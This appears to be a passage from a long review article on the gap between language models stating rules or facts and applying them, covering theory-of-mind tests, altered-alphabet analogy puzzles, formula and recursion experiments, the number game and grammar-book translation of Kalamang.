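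A gap between defining a concept and using it may sometimes come from the definition itself. The accepted definition of a haiku settles most cases, but philosophers can find exceptions to almost any definition of forgiveness. Someone who gives a reasonable definition of forgiveness and then misjudges a case may have applied that definition correctly.

### Knowing what someone believes

Tests of theory of mind examine the same gap more closely. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend, and how that affects what they do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) has three questions for each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. The second is whether she will pay for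 the chips or report them. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable.

The first question is explicit, while the other two are applied because the model has to infer that Mary's knowledge matters. Guessing would give 50% on each question. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5 in a later version of the paper.

| Model | Does the character know? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
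|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o did so much worse than guessing on the third question that it must have been making a systematic mistake. It usually called the character's behaviour unreasonable, as though the character knew what the reader knows. A model might also think the question is whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. The researchers tried other wordings on three models, but none scored above 30%.

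Unlike the potemkin study, this one includes a small human baseline. People answered all three questions for 50 of the stories, and their accuracy fell much less than the models' between the explicit question and the applied ones. But people can have the same problem. Gu and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Ian Apperly in which people made many errors on a task that required them to consider what another person could not see.

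SimpleToM has a weakness that makes the explicit scores hard to interpret. In every story, the character is unaware of the crucial fact, so a model that always answered no to the first question would score 100%. Similarly, the behaviour is always reasonable, so a model that almost always answered "not reasonable" would score close to zero. Gu and colleagues chose this design because, if Mary knew about the mould, a model could predict her behaviour from the facts without considering her beliefs. But a few such stories would have shown whether models distinguish people who know from people who don't.

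The applied scores can improve greatly when the prompt includes the model's own answer to the first question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o's rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on behaviour but reached only 42.2% on judgment.

A general instruction to think step by step helped less. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake was dangerous and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning left out whether the neighbour knew about the snake. Adding an instruction to think about what each person is aware of raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 87.4% on behaviour and 86.7% on judgment. With both that instruction and the reminder, the three models tested averaged between 94% and 97% across all the questions.

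### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, from October 2026, compares three small models on SimpleToM and other tests. In the most striking result, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the explicit questions in SimpleToM correctly but only 27.5% of the applied ones. The gap was much smaller on OpenToM, which uses longer stories with several characters, and on DynToM, which follows changes in characters' mental states over five scenes. On each of these two tests, one model scored higher on the applied questions than on the explicit ones.

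| Test | Model | Explicit | Applied | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 27.5% | 71.9 |
| SimpleToM | GPT-oss-20B | 100.0% | 36.4% | 63.6 |
| SimpleToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4% | 62.4% | 21.0 |
| OpenToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.1% | 40.9% | 5.2 |
| OpenToM | GPT-oss-20B | 35.1% | 35.9% | −0.8 |
| OpenToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.5% | 38.0% | 8.5 |
| DynToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 13.7 |
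| DynToM | GPT-oss-20B | 16.6% | 11.7% | 4.9 |
| DynToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.5% | 37.8% | −7.3 |

Where the gaps were smaller, the models did poorly on both kinds of question, given that guessing gives about 25% on OpenToM and 14% on DynToM. The questions in OpenToM are also less closely matched. In one story, Amir likes scarves and watches Diego move one from a basket to a donation bin. The explicit question asks how Amir feels about this, and the applied one asks how full he thinks the basket is. His feelings don't affect how full he thinks it is, so a model could get the first question right and the second wrong without having failed to apply its first answer.

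The size of the gap on SimpleToM also depends on how researchers collect the answers. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B judged behaviour correctly 23.4% of the time, while the October study reported 74.0% for the same model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 54.6% and 26.2%. The October study calculated the probability each model assigned to each option and selected the most probable one, rather than asking the model to write an answer. Each extra word lowers an option's probability, so this method can favour short options. It also puts GPT-oss-20B at a disadvantage, because that model normally reasons in writing before it answers. GPT-oss scored 100% on the explicit questions and 3.1% on judgment, as one would expect if it gave nearly the same answer to every story.

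### What the recoveries say about competence

The October study considers two explanations for the gap. The models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a prediction (a lack of competence), or they may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it under ordinary conditions (a failure of performance).

The researchers tried several kinds of help, including the reminder from SimpleToM and putting answered questions about similar stories in the context. They also trained the model briefly on those answered questions, changing a small number of added weights, and undid the changes before the next test. On SimpleToM, the reminder alone raised Llama's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. The brief training alone raised it to only 37.1%, and the two together raised it to 69.7%. Most of the recovery therefore required no change to the model's weights.

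Gick and Holyoak's hint about the fortress story is a human parallel. In both cases, success after the hint shows that the solver had the knowledge and could use it. But the hint also makes the problem easier by identifying what is relevant. Predicting what Mary will do is easy once someone has pointed out that her ignorance matters. In everyday life nobody points this out, so noticing it is part of the skill.

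Answered examples raised some scores and lowered others. With them, Llama's accuracy on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy on judgment fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. On OpenToM, examples raised Qwen's applied score from 38.0% to 66.5% and lowered GPT-oss's from 35.9% to 26.2%. The examples may have supplied relevant facts or shifted the model towards a particular answer. An improvement from examples is therefore weaker evidence that the model already had the knowledge than an improvement after a reminder based on its own answer.

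DynToM gives the best evidence that models can fail for reasons other than a missing reminder. The researchers gave the models a table of the characters' correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in each scene. Even with this table, the models often failed to work out how the characters' states had changed. Qwen scored only 42.2% overall, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%. This does not prove that they lacked the ability altogether, since another prompt might have worked better.

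### Larger models and tests that require action

The three models in the October study have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. According to *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, leading models from earlier in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than their predecessors on a test of beliefs. The test counts a scenario only if the model answers every version of the question correctly. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, scored 12.3%. The newer models still did worse than people, who score almost the same however the question is asked.

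Other experiments require models to act on what they know about beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues gave people and six leading models 600 tasks in which they had to make another character believe something by moving objects and directing people. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, although changes of context affected it more than them. It did much better than on SimpleToM's judgment questions, where it scored 40.0%, even though planning how to change someone's belief seems harder than judging whether Mary was reasonable to pay for her chips. In the persuasion tasks, the model is told that a belief is what matters, so it does not have to notice this itself.

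Models did less well at discovering motives from behaviour. In the games studied in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (2026), people predicted other players' moves by reasoning about their motives. The models' predictions did not improve over repeated rounds, and unlike people, the models could not apply what they had learned about a player to a new situation.

*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that models match people on static tests of theory of mind and represent beliefs separately from reality. Those representations can influence a model's answers, but their connections to planning are brittle and often need explicit activation, such as the reminder about what Mary knows.

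## Extending a rule to unfamiliar cases

The story of Mary and her mouldy chips takes place in a familiar world, but other tests examine whether a model can apply a rule to unfamiliar material. In *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* (Science News, early 2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls reliably doing the right thing in a new situation "the core of what understanding actually means".

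### Puzzles in an altered alphabet

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter puzzles in the 1980s as a simple way to study analogies. In a typical one, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change q r s t in the same way. The last letter was replaced by the next one in the alphabet, so the answer is q r s u.

Now suppose that the puzzle comes with its own alphabet, in which b and u have traded places and every other letter is where it usually is:

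a u c d e … r s t b v w x y z

The first string becomes a u c d, which changes to a u c e, and the solver again has to change q r s t. The rule is the same as before, but in this alphabet the letter after t is b, so the answer is q r s b. Someone who answers q r s u has followed the usual alphabet out of habit instead of using this one.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 did better than 57 undergraduates on most types of these letter puzzles. Hodel and West (2023) challenged this in a *Response*. When they changed the alphabet and the size of the steps, GPT-3 did much worse than people. Their test was what *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls a counterfactual task, which needs the same reasoning as a standard task but changes the usual conditions. A model should do about equally well on both tasks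 if its method is general, but worse on the changed task if its method depends on the usual conditions.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested about 260 people and three models on letter puzzles. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the solver the new order. The puzzles used six kinds of change: adding the next letter, moving the last letter forward in the alphabet, moving the first letter back in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter, repairing a wrong letter and sorting. Harder puzzles added up to three complications, such as reversing the second string or doubling each of its letters. The scores below are averages over normal and altered alphabets.

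| Twists | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the puzzles without twists, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models did worse when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. People found the twists hard too. GPT-3's score for one twist looks better than it should because GPT-3, unlike the people and the other two models, didn't have to solve those puzzles with symbols.

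The models could mostly follow the new letter order. When Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a letter and asked for the next one, it was almost always right, even when the letters had moved. GPT-3.5 was less reliable. It seems to have had more trouble with an almost normal alphabet than with a thoroughly scrambled one, which suggests that it was falling back on the usual order. According to their first paper on the subject, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), in cases that involved a moved letter, GPT-3.5 correctly named the letter before a given one only 49% of the time when two letters had traded places, compared with 87% when 20 had moved.

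People's wrong answers were often defensible. If a b c d becomes a b c e, someone might change i j k l to i j k e by following the rule "replace the last letter with e". Answers that fit an alternative rule made up 39% of the people's errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

All three models are now outdated. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and none of the three was trained as a reasoning model or told to work step by step. Lewis and Mitchell left tests of both for later work. The title of the published version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, no longer refers to language models in general.

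### The dispute over counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argue in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. Their alphabet began with x y l k w b f z t n, continued with j r q a h v g m and ended with u o p d i c s e.

In one puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. In the puzzle's reordered alphabet, v is 16th and m is 18th, so the last letter moves forward two steps. The letter f is 7th and t is 9th, so the answer is k w b t. GPT-4 was bad at this kind of counting. When Webb and colleagues asked it how far apart two letters were, for gaps of up to two steps in either direction, it was right 10.8% of the time.

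GPT-4 without code execution solved 21.7% of the puzzles. A version that could write and run code did about as well as the 196 people in the study. The researchers hadn't told it to use code or that positions mattered, but it usually wrote a short program to look them up. When they told it not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Letting the version without code execution reason in writing helped less.

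Lewis and Mitchell answer that these puzzles don't require numbered positions. If b f z t becomes b f z n, the solver only has to see that n comes after t. The solver can then change p d i c to p d i s, because s comes after c. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter puzzles to avoid arithmetic.

They are right about one-step puzzles, but their check on the alphabet was easier than the puzzle. In the check, the solver is given a letter and has to name the next one. In the puzzle, the solver has to notice how two letters are related, which is part of finding the rule, and GPT-4 could not do this reliably. However, the version with code worked out for itself that it should compare positions, which is hard to explain if it had no idea what the puzzle required.

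Code did not remove all the failures. Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint breaks down the errors on 120 puzzles, and the version with code solved 70 of them:

| Type of puzzle | Solved by GPT-4 with code |
|---|---|
| Repairing a wrong letter | 0 of 20 |
| Sorting | 6 of 20 |
| The other four types | 64 of 80 |

Nine of the 16 errors in the last row came from two-step puzzles about extending a sequence. In those cases GPT-4 did not use code to measure the gap and treated it as one step.

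Many of the repair and sorting errors were reasonable answers to an ambiguous question. In one puzzle, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The expected answer is j r q a h, which puts the letters in the order of the new alphabet. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 20 wrong repairs, 16 followed an alternative rule that fitted the example. Lewis and Mitchell also objected that code helped less with repair and sorting problems, but the failures there seem to come from choosing a different rule rather than from failing to find one.

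Among recent models, GPT-5.4 rarely makes either kind of error, but others still have trouble with repairing and sorting. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models in November 2026 on 1,200 puzzles using Webb and colleagues' design. People in the earlier study solved 51.5% of the two-step puzzles.

| Model | One-step puzzles | Two-step puzzles | Weakest type of two-step puzzle |
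|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% | Extending, 93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% | Repairing, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% | Sorting, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% | Repairing, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% | Repairing, 7% |

Four of the five models beat the human score, though the people had taken the test years earlier, in an online session of at most ten minutes. Some of the gap between models may reflect how much each one reasoned before answering, which Long and colleagues did not match across models. GPT-5.4's score on one-step puzzles fell to 89.3% at its lowest effort setting. Long and colleagues also used only one scrambled alphabet, and Webb and colleagues had already posted their puzzles online, so newer models may have trained on them. Using a new alphabet for every puzzle would be a better test.

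Lewis and Mitchell found another weakness that counting does not explain. They gave people and models grids of numbers with one entry missing. GPT-4 solved 81.0% of the grids when the gap was in the bottom right corner but only 47.7% when it could be anywhere, even though it always located the gap in a separate check. People solved 71.5% and 77.1% respectively. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference for people or GPT-4, so unfamiliar symbols were not always the obstacle. However, GPT-4 had to answer immediately, and it could complete a grid with the gap at the end by continuing the text.

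### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued, in a reading of Wittgenstein, that any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose that you have only ever added numbers below 57, and someone asks for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another operation, "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

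On that reading, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have done fits both operations, so your past answers can't show which one you meant. The sceptic accepts ordinary arithmetic and asks only what makes it true that your word "plus" refers to addition.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to language models. A model's training data and any test of the model are both finite sets of examples, even if the test uses out-of-distribution material. A high score therefore does not establish which rule the model has learned.

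The argument also applies to people. Kripke answers that a community settles which uses of a word are correct by continuing to correct its members. Barman and colleagues reply that a person takes part in this practice, while a model under test faces only a fixed set of past judgments. They suggest testing abstraction (replacing particular values with variables to get a general function) and recursion (applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output), two abilities that could take a learner beyond its examples. These tests are also finite, so they would not satisfy the sceptic, but they can show whether a model states a rule correctly and keeps to it.

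A model that fails on longer sums is not necessarily following a rule like quus. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on sums with numbers of up to 20 digits. It got 76% of those sums right, but none with numbers of 21 or 22 digits. Someone following quus would make consistent errors, and these scores do not show that the model's errors were consistent. When the researchers added markers that helped the model line up the columns, it got 73% of the sums with 21 or 22 digits right, and 34% of those with 23 or 24.

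### Writing a formula and using it

The main experiments tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, the largest with 70 billion parameters. To test abstraction, Barman and colleagues used 214 pairs of word problems. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model is told to call these quantities *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and should produce this formula for her income:

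*f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) = (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*

The model then has to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × $17 = $3,485.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problems about equally well without a formula (91.6% and 90.2%). When each model used its formula, Qwen3-32B solved 86.9% and Qwen3-8B solved only 72.0%. An ordinary test would have missed most of this difference.

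When quantities had up to 13 digits, two models usually found the right rule but often failed at the arithmetic. Qwen3-32B's score for using its formula fell to 43.5%. It had written the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems, and it solved 181 of those 191 with ordinary quantities but only 90 with large ones. Llama-3.1-70B still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time, but its score for using it fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. The models had no calculator and had to give exact answers.

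On 190 simpler problems, Qwen3-8B gave the right number for 90.0% and the right formula for 64.7%. Some of that gap may come from the marking, which required an exact match and could reject a correct formula written in another form. Giving the model five worked examples narrowed the gap from 25 to 15 percentage points.

### Following a rule step by step

The researchers gave the models a recursive procedure for adding two numbers one column at a time. To add 95 and 17, the model adds 5 and 7, writes 2 and carries 1. It then removes the last digit of each number and repeats the procedure, adding 9, 1 and the carried 1 to get 11, so it writes 1 and carries 1 again. No digits remain, so it puts the carried 1 in front and gets 112. The models had to write out every step before giving the answer.

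Each step of addition is easy, but the models' accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%.

Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct written record. For 55,900 + 40,560, it removed the digits properly but wrote 0 at every step, and then gave the right answer, 96,460. Across the test, it got the new carry right about half the time, no better than always writing the same digit. It evidently found most of its correct sums by some method other than the one in the instructions. The instructions still helped it with long numbers. Without them, it got 26% of the 35-digit sums right when it answered directly, and 14% when it worked step by step in its own way.

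The same thing happened in geometry, where the models received a rule and had to decide, for example, whether three points lay on a line. OLMo-2-32B gave the right yes-or-no answer to 57.4% of the problems, but its working was correct in only 17.6%. Llama-3.1-70B did better, with 80.0% for answers and 69.0% for working. Only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B nearly always showed correct working when their answers were right.

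Barman and colleagues describe their experiments as deliberately narrow. The researchers chose which quantities to turn into variables, so the models did not have to. The word problems came from a published test that may have been in the training data, and no independent reviewer checked the new versions. Better training or tools might extend the models' range. The researchers also switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode, in which the models reason at length before answering. They tested none of the leading models of 2026 and no people. Most adults know how to add two 35-digit numbers, but many would make a mistake, especially without paper.

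### Guessing a rule from one number

If examples never determine a single rule, a learner needs a way to choose among the rules that fit. The number game shows how people choose. Players see one or more numbers between 1 and 100 and judge which other numbers belong with them. After seeing 15, a player might use a rule, such as multiples of 5, or judge by similarity and pick numbers near 15. People also infer a rule from a few examples in grid puzzles, but in the number game they can start guessing after just one.

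Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people's answers and those of OpenAI's o1-mini with a Bayesian model, a mathematical account of how evidence should change one's beliefs. If *h* is a possible concept and *X* is the set of examples, then

P(*h* | *X*) = P(*X* | *h*) × P(*h*) / Σ P(*X* | *h′*) × P(*h′*)

P(*h*) is how plausible the concept was beforehand, and the sum runs over all the concepts under consideration. P(*X* | *h*) is the chance of drawing those examples from the concept at random. It is zero if any example does not fit the concept. If all *n* examples fit a concept with *k* members, it is (1/*k*)^*n*, so each additional example that fits favors smaller concepts over larger ones.

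With only three concepts, all equally plausible at first, the calculation gives these probabilities:

| Concept | Members | After 15 | After 15 and 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 5 | 20 | 31% | 89% |
| Numbers from 10 to 20 | 11 | 57% | 0% |
| Numbers from 15 to 70 | 56 | 11% | 11% |

The model calculates the chance that a new number belongs by adding up the probabilities of the concepts that include it. Given only the number 15 as an example, it assigns 12 a 57% chance because 12 is close to 15, and 90 a 31% chance because 90 is also a multiple of 5. The full version includes many more rules and every possible range of numbers. A setting called the rule bias determines how much of the initial probability goes to rules rather than ranges.

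The researchers used people's published answers for 255 sets of examples and asked o1-mini about each set ten times. After one example, people's answers combined rules and similarity, much as the Bayesian model predicts, but o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. Its answers became more like the Bayesian model's as it saw more examples, and with four examples they matched the model's about as closely as people's answers did.

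The fitted model had a rule bias of 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, so both favoured rules. They differed more in how they used the initial probabilities. The version of the model that fitted o1-mini best, and people worst, leaves out these probabilities and selects the concept that makes the examples most likely. After a single example, 15, that concept is "15 and nothing else", which makes the example certain.

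It is debatable whether o1-mini failed, since no answer is wrong when the only evidence is one number. The human results are also averages over at least nine people. If some thought of multiples of 5 and others of numbers near 15, the average would reflect both rules and similarity even if no individual used both. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B gave less systematic answers than o1-mini. Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of newer models.

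### Failures of principle and failures of execution

If a model states a rule correctly and does much better once the mechanical work gets easier, it has probably grasped the rule but failed to carry it out. In one clear case, Barman and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B rules that combined up to five operations, such as adding, doubling and squaring. The model got 99.6% of the individual calculations right, but only 27.5% of the combined ones when it had to give the final answer immediately. When the instructions also asked for the intermediate results, it got 97.2% of the combined ones right. The errors with 13-digit quantities are of this kind, and so are many of GPT-4's errors in the scrambled alphabet, since it could solve those puzzles once it had a program to find the positions.

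Failures to grasp the principle are harder to demonstrate. When GPT-4 repaired the wrong letter, or o1-mini did not go beyond 15, they applied a different rule from the one that most people or the examiner took the examples to illustrate. This difference matters in practice because people rely on each other to generalise in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the models can't form rules. Qwen3-8B provides stronger evidence, since it could solve word problems directly but not through a formula of its own.

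Qwen3-32B's addition records fit neither description. The model had the procedure in its context, so it did not have to discover a principle, and it could often add the numbers correctly. But it did not follow the procedure, and its correct answers hid this.

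## Learning to translate from a grammar book

To translate with a grammar book, a reader has to find the rules that matter for a particular sentence among hundreds of pages, then apply several of them together. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues turned this into a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates between English and Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua. The model gets a grammar of about 500 pages by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and a few hundred example sentences with translations. Kalamang has almost no written material online, so a model can't have learned much of it in training.

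The whole book was too long for many models, so Tanzer and colleagues prepared shorter versions, which *Cartridges* (2025) describes. One, of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), contains an overview chapter, the word list and a table of morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words). Another, of about 100,000 tokens, contains the chapters they thought most important for translation.

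A person who did not speak Kalamang took the test with similar materials. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) reports that the early models could do part of the task but did worse than this person. Google's Gemini 1.5 also did worse than this person in 2024, although its context could hold the entire book.

The human baseline is rough. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the person could learn from the test sentences while taking the test. When Google evaluated Gemini, the person also rated both the model's translations and their own. Each translation direction had only 50 test sentences, which were short and easy.

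The test uses chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters it shares with a reference translation. A variant called chrF++ also counts shared words and pairs of words, so word order affects the score.

### Separating explanations from examples

The book contains more than a thousand translated examples as well as explanations, so a model that translates well with it may not have learned from the explanations. Many of the examples come with a gloss, which labels each part of a word. In a sentence about a dog eating a fish, the word *sorat* appears as *sor=at* with the gloss "fish=OBJ", which shows that *-at* marks the object. Aycock and colleagues separated the examples from the explanations and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash in various combinations. They merged the two sets of test sentences into one set of 100.

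| Material in the context | chrF++ into Kalamang | chrF++ into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only, as they stand in the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples only, cleaned up and glossed | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole book and 400 more translated sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Aycock and colleagues report that the explanations raised scores by 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered them by 0.3 for translation into English, but these figures rest on different comparisons. The 0.7 compares the whole book with the cleaned-up examples, while the 0.3 compares it with the examples as they appear in the book. By the second comparison, the explanations added 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang. The researchers also report that quality dropped by up to 8 points without the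 examples, which is roughly the difference between examples alone and explanations alone. Removing the examples from the whole book lowered scores by 11.8 points into Kalamang and 6.9 into English.

When Gemini had no other material, the explanations doubled its score in both directions. Aycock and colleagues think this kind of gain comes from vocabulary. They could predict the score for each combination from the share of the test's words that appeared in the context, and the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond this. But material that contains more Kalamang words often contains more grammar too, so the analysis cannot fully separate the two.

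Other results supported this. The researchers trained a small translation model on the book's examples, and it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost as high as Gemini with the whole book, though it did worse into English. They also tested Gemini on Nepali and Guarani, which it had probably seen in training. The Nepali book made little difference. The Guarani book lowered the score for translating into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, while using only its examples gave 25.8. A long text full of linguistic terms may have distracted the model.

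### Where grammatical knowledge helped

Aycock and colleagues then tried two tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In the first, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with some or all of its words rearranged. In the second, it had to write the glosses.

Grammatical knowledge helped with both tasks only when it was presented as a list of features instead of the book's explanations. The researchers took Kalamang's features, such as its word order, from a database that linguists maintain and wrote each one as a standard sentence. With this list and the book's examples, Gemini was up to 3 percentage points better at picking the real sentence than with the examples alone, and up to 8 points better than with the whole book. In glossing, it labelled 46.1% of morphemes correctly with the list and the examples, 45.4% with the examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0%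 with only the explanations.

An advantage of 0.7 points on 97 sentences is too small to mean much, but the drop of more than 5 points when Gemini got the explanations as well as the examples is harder to dismiss. The list of features was about 68,000 tokens long and the explanations 81,000, so length alone does not explain the difference. Visser wrote the book to describe Kalamang to linguists, not to teach it.

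### Why understood explanations might add nothing

Gemini's translation score could have stayed the same for reasons other than a failure to understand the explanations. Aycock and colleagues say that their results do not show that models cannot understand books in general.

The metric can miss grammatical errors. "The fish ate the dog" scores about 67 on chrF against the reference "The dog ate the fish", and about 66 on chrF++, although it reverses the meaning. By comparison, Gemini scored below 50 in every Kalamang test. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, found that systems often scored between 23 and 53 on chrF in tasks where none of them got any answer exactly right. Both metrics give plenty of credit for finding the right words, which examples and word lists supply directly, and much less for putting them together correctly. This cannot fully account for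 the results, however, because the explanations also failed to help with glossing, which tests grammar more directly.

The examples may also make the rules redundant. A reader who has many times seen *-at* glossed as an object marker gains little from a paragraph that says the same thing. Gick and Holyoak's students likewise gained little from a sentence stating the principle of the fortress story, though they could presumably understand it. Aycock and colleagues suggest that people differ from models here, because people tend to learn such tasks best from examples with explanations. They did not test any people on the divided book, so this is a guess.

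Gemini also had no chance to work anything out before answering, because the researchers told it to put its translation on the first line and scored only that line. A human translator who had to answer immediately might not get much use from a grammar book either. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests translation without a grammar book, found that turning on reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons. Reasoning did not help every model judge grammar, and for Mistral Small 4 the correlation between its judgments and the right answers fell by 0.28.

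### Translating with rules alone

If examples can make rules redundant, a fairer test is to leave the examples out. Petty and colleagues did this with pairs of invented languages. They gave the model a formal grammar of both languages and a sentence to translate, but no translated sentences. Each rule has two halves, one per language. A simplified version for English and Japanese would include these:

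- sentence → ⟨subject + verb phrase, subject + verb phrase⟩
- verb phrase → ⟨verb + object, object + verb⟩
- verb → ⟨open, *akemasu*⟩

To translate "I open the box", the model identifies "open the box" as a verb phrase, puts the object before the verb, and replaces each word with its counterpart to get *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. The experiment used only new words, so a model could not recognise the languages. A translation counted only if it was completely correct, which avoids the problem with chrF.

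GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules and words that a human language needs, and noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. Some loss on longer sentences is inevitable when every word must be right. A model that gets each word right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would get 67% of 20-word sentences entirely right and 36% of 50-word ones.

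The errors suggest that GPT-5 had more trouble carrying out the rules than grasping them. Changing the word order made almost no difference, even when the object came first and the subject last, a very rare order among the world's languages. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the list, omitting words and leaving them untranslated. The writing system mattered a great deal. GPT-5 did best when the second language used the Latin alphabet and worse when it used Cyrillic or Hebrew letters. With Hebrew letters and vowel marks it got nothing right, although the grammar was no harder.

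Petty and colleagues conclude that models can use a description of a language even without example translations, which qualifies the finding of Aycock and colleagues. But their rules were in formal notation, and each word usually had only one counterpart in the other language. A grammar book gives its rules in prose, with exceptions, and the reader has to work out when they apply.

### Repeating the test with prose rules

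Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) returned to Kalamang in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, using a small model, Qwen3-4B. They trained it on other languages by reinforcement learning, rewarding translations with high chrF scores, to improve its use of the material in its context. The model reasoned in writing before it translated. They then repeated the training and the test, leaving out one kind of material each time.

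| Material left out | chrF into Kalamang | chrF into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Grammar passages | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Example sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Dictionary entries | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| All three | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Grammar again mattered least, even for a model that could reason and had trained on this kind of task. However, the context contained only two passages from the grammar. A program had chosen them because they shared letter sequences with the sentence to be translated, so they may not have explained how that sentence was constructed.

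Finding the right rule seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, cite a 2025 study that identified it as a bottleneck and also found that models struggled to apply complex rules. In their own experiment, they gave several models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families only the dictionary entries and grammar rules relevant to each sentence, so the models didn't have to search for them. The models translated into English from Xibe, a language of northwest China, and Chintang, a language of Nepal.

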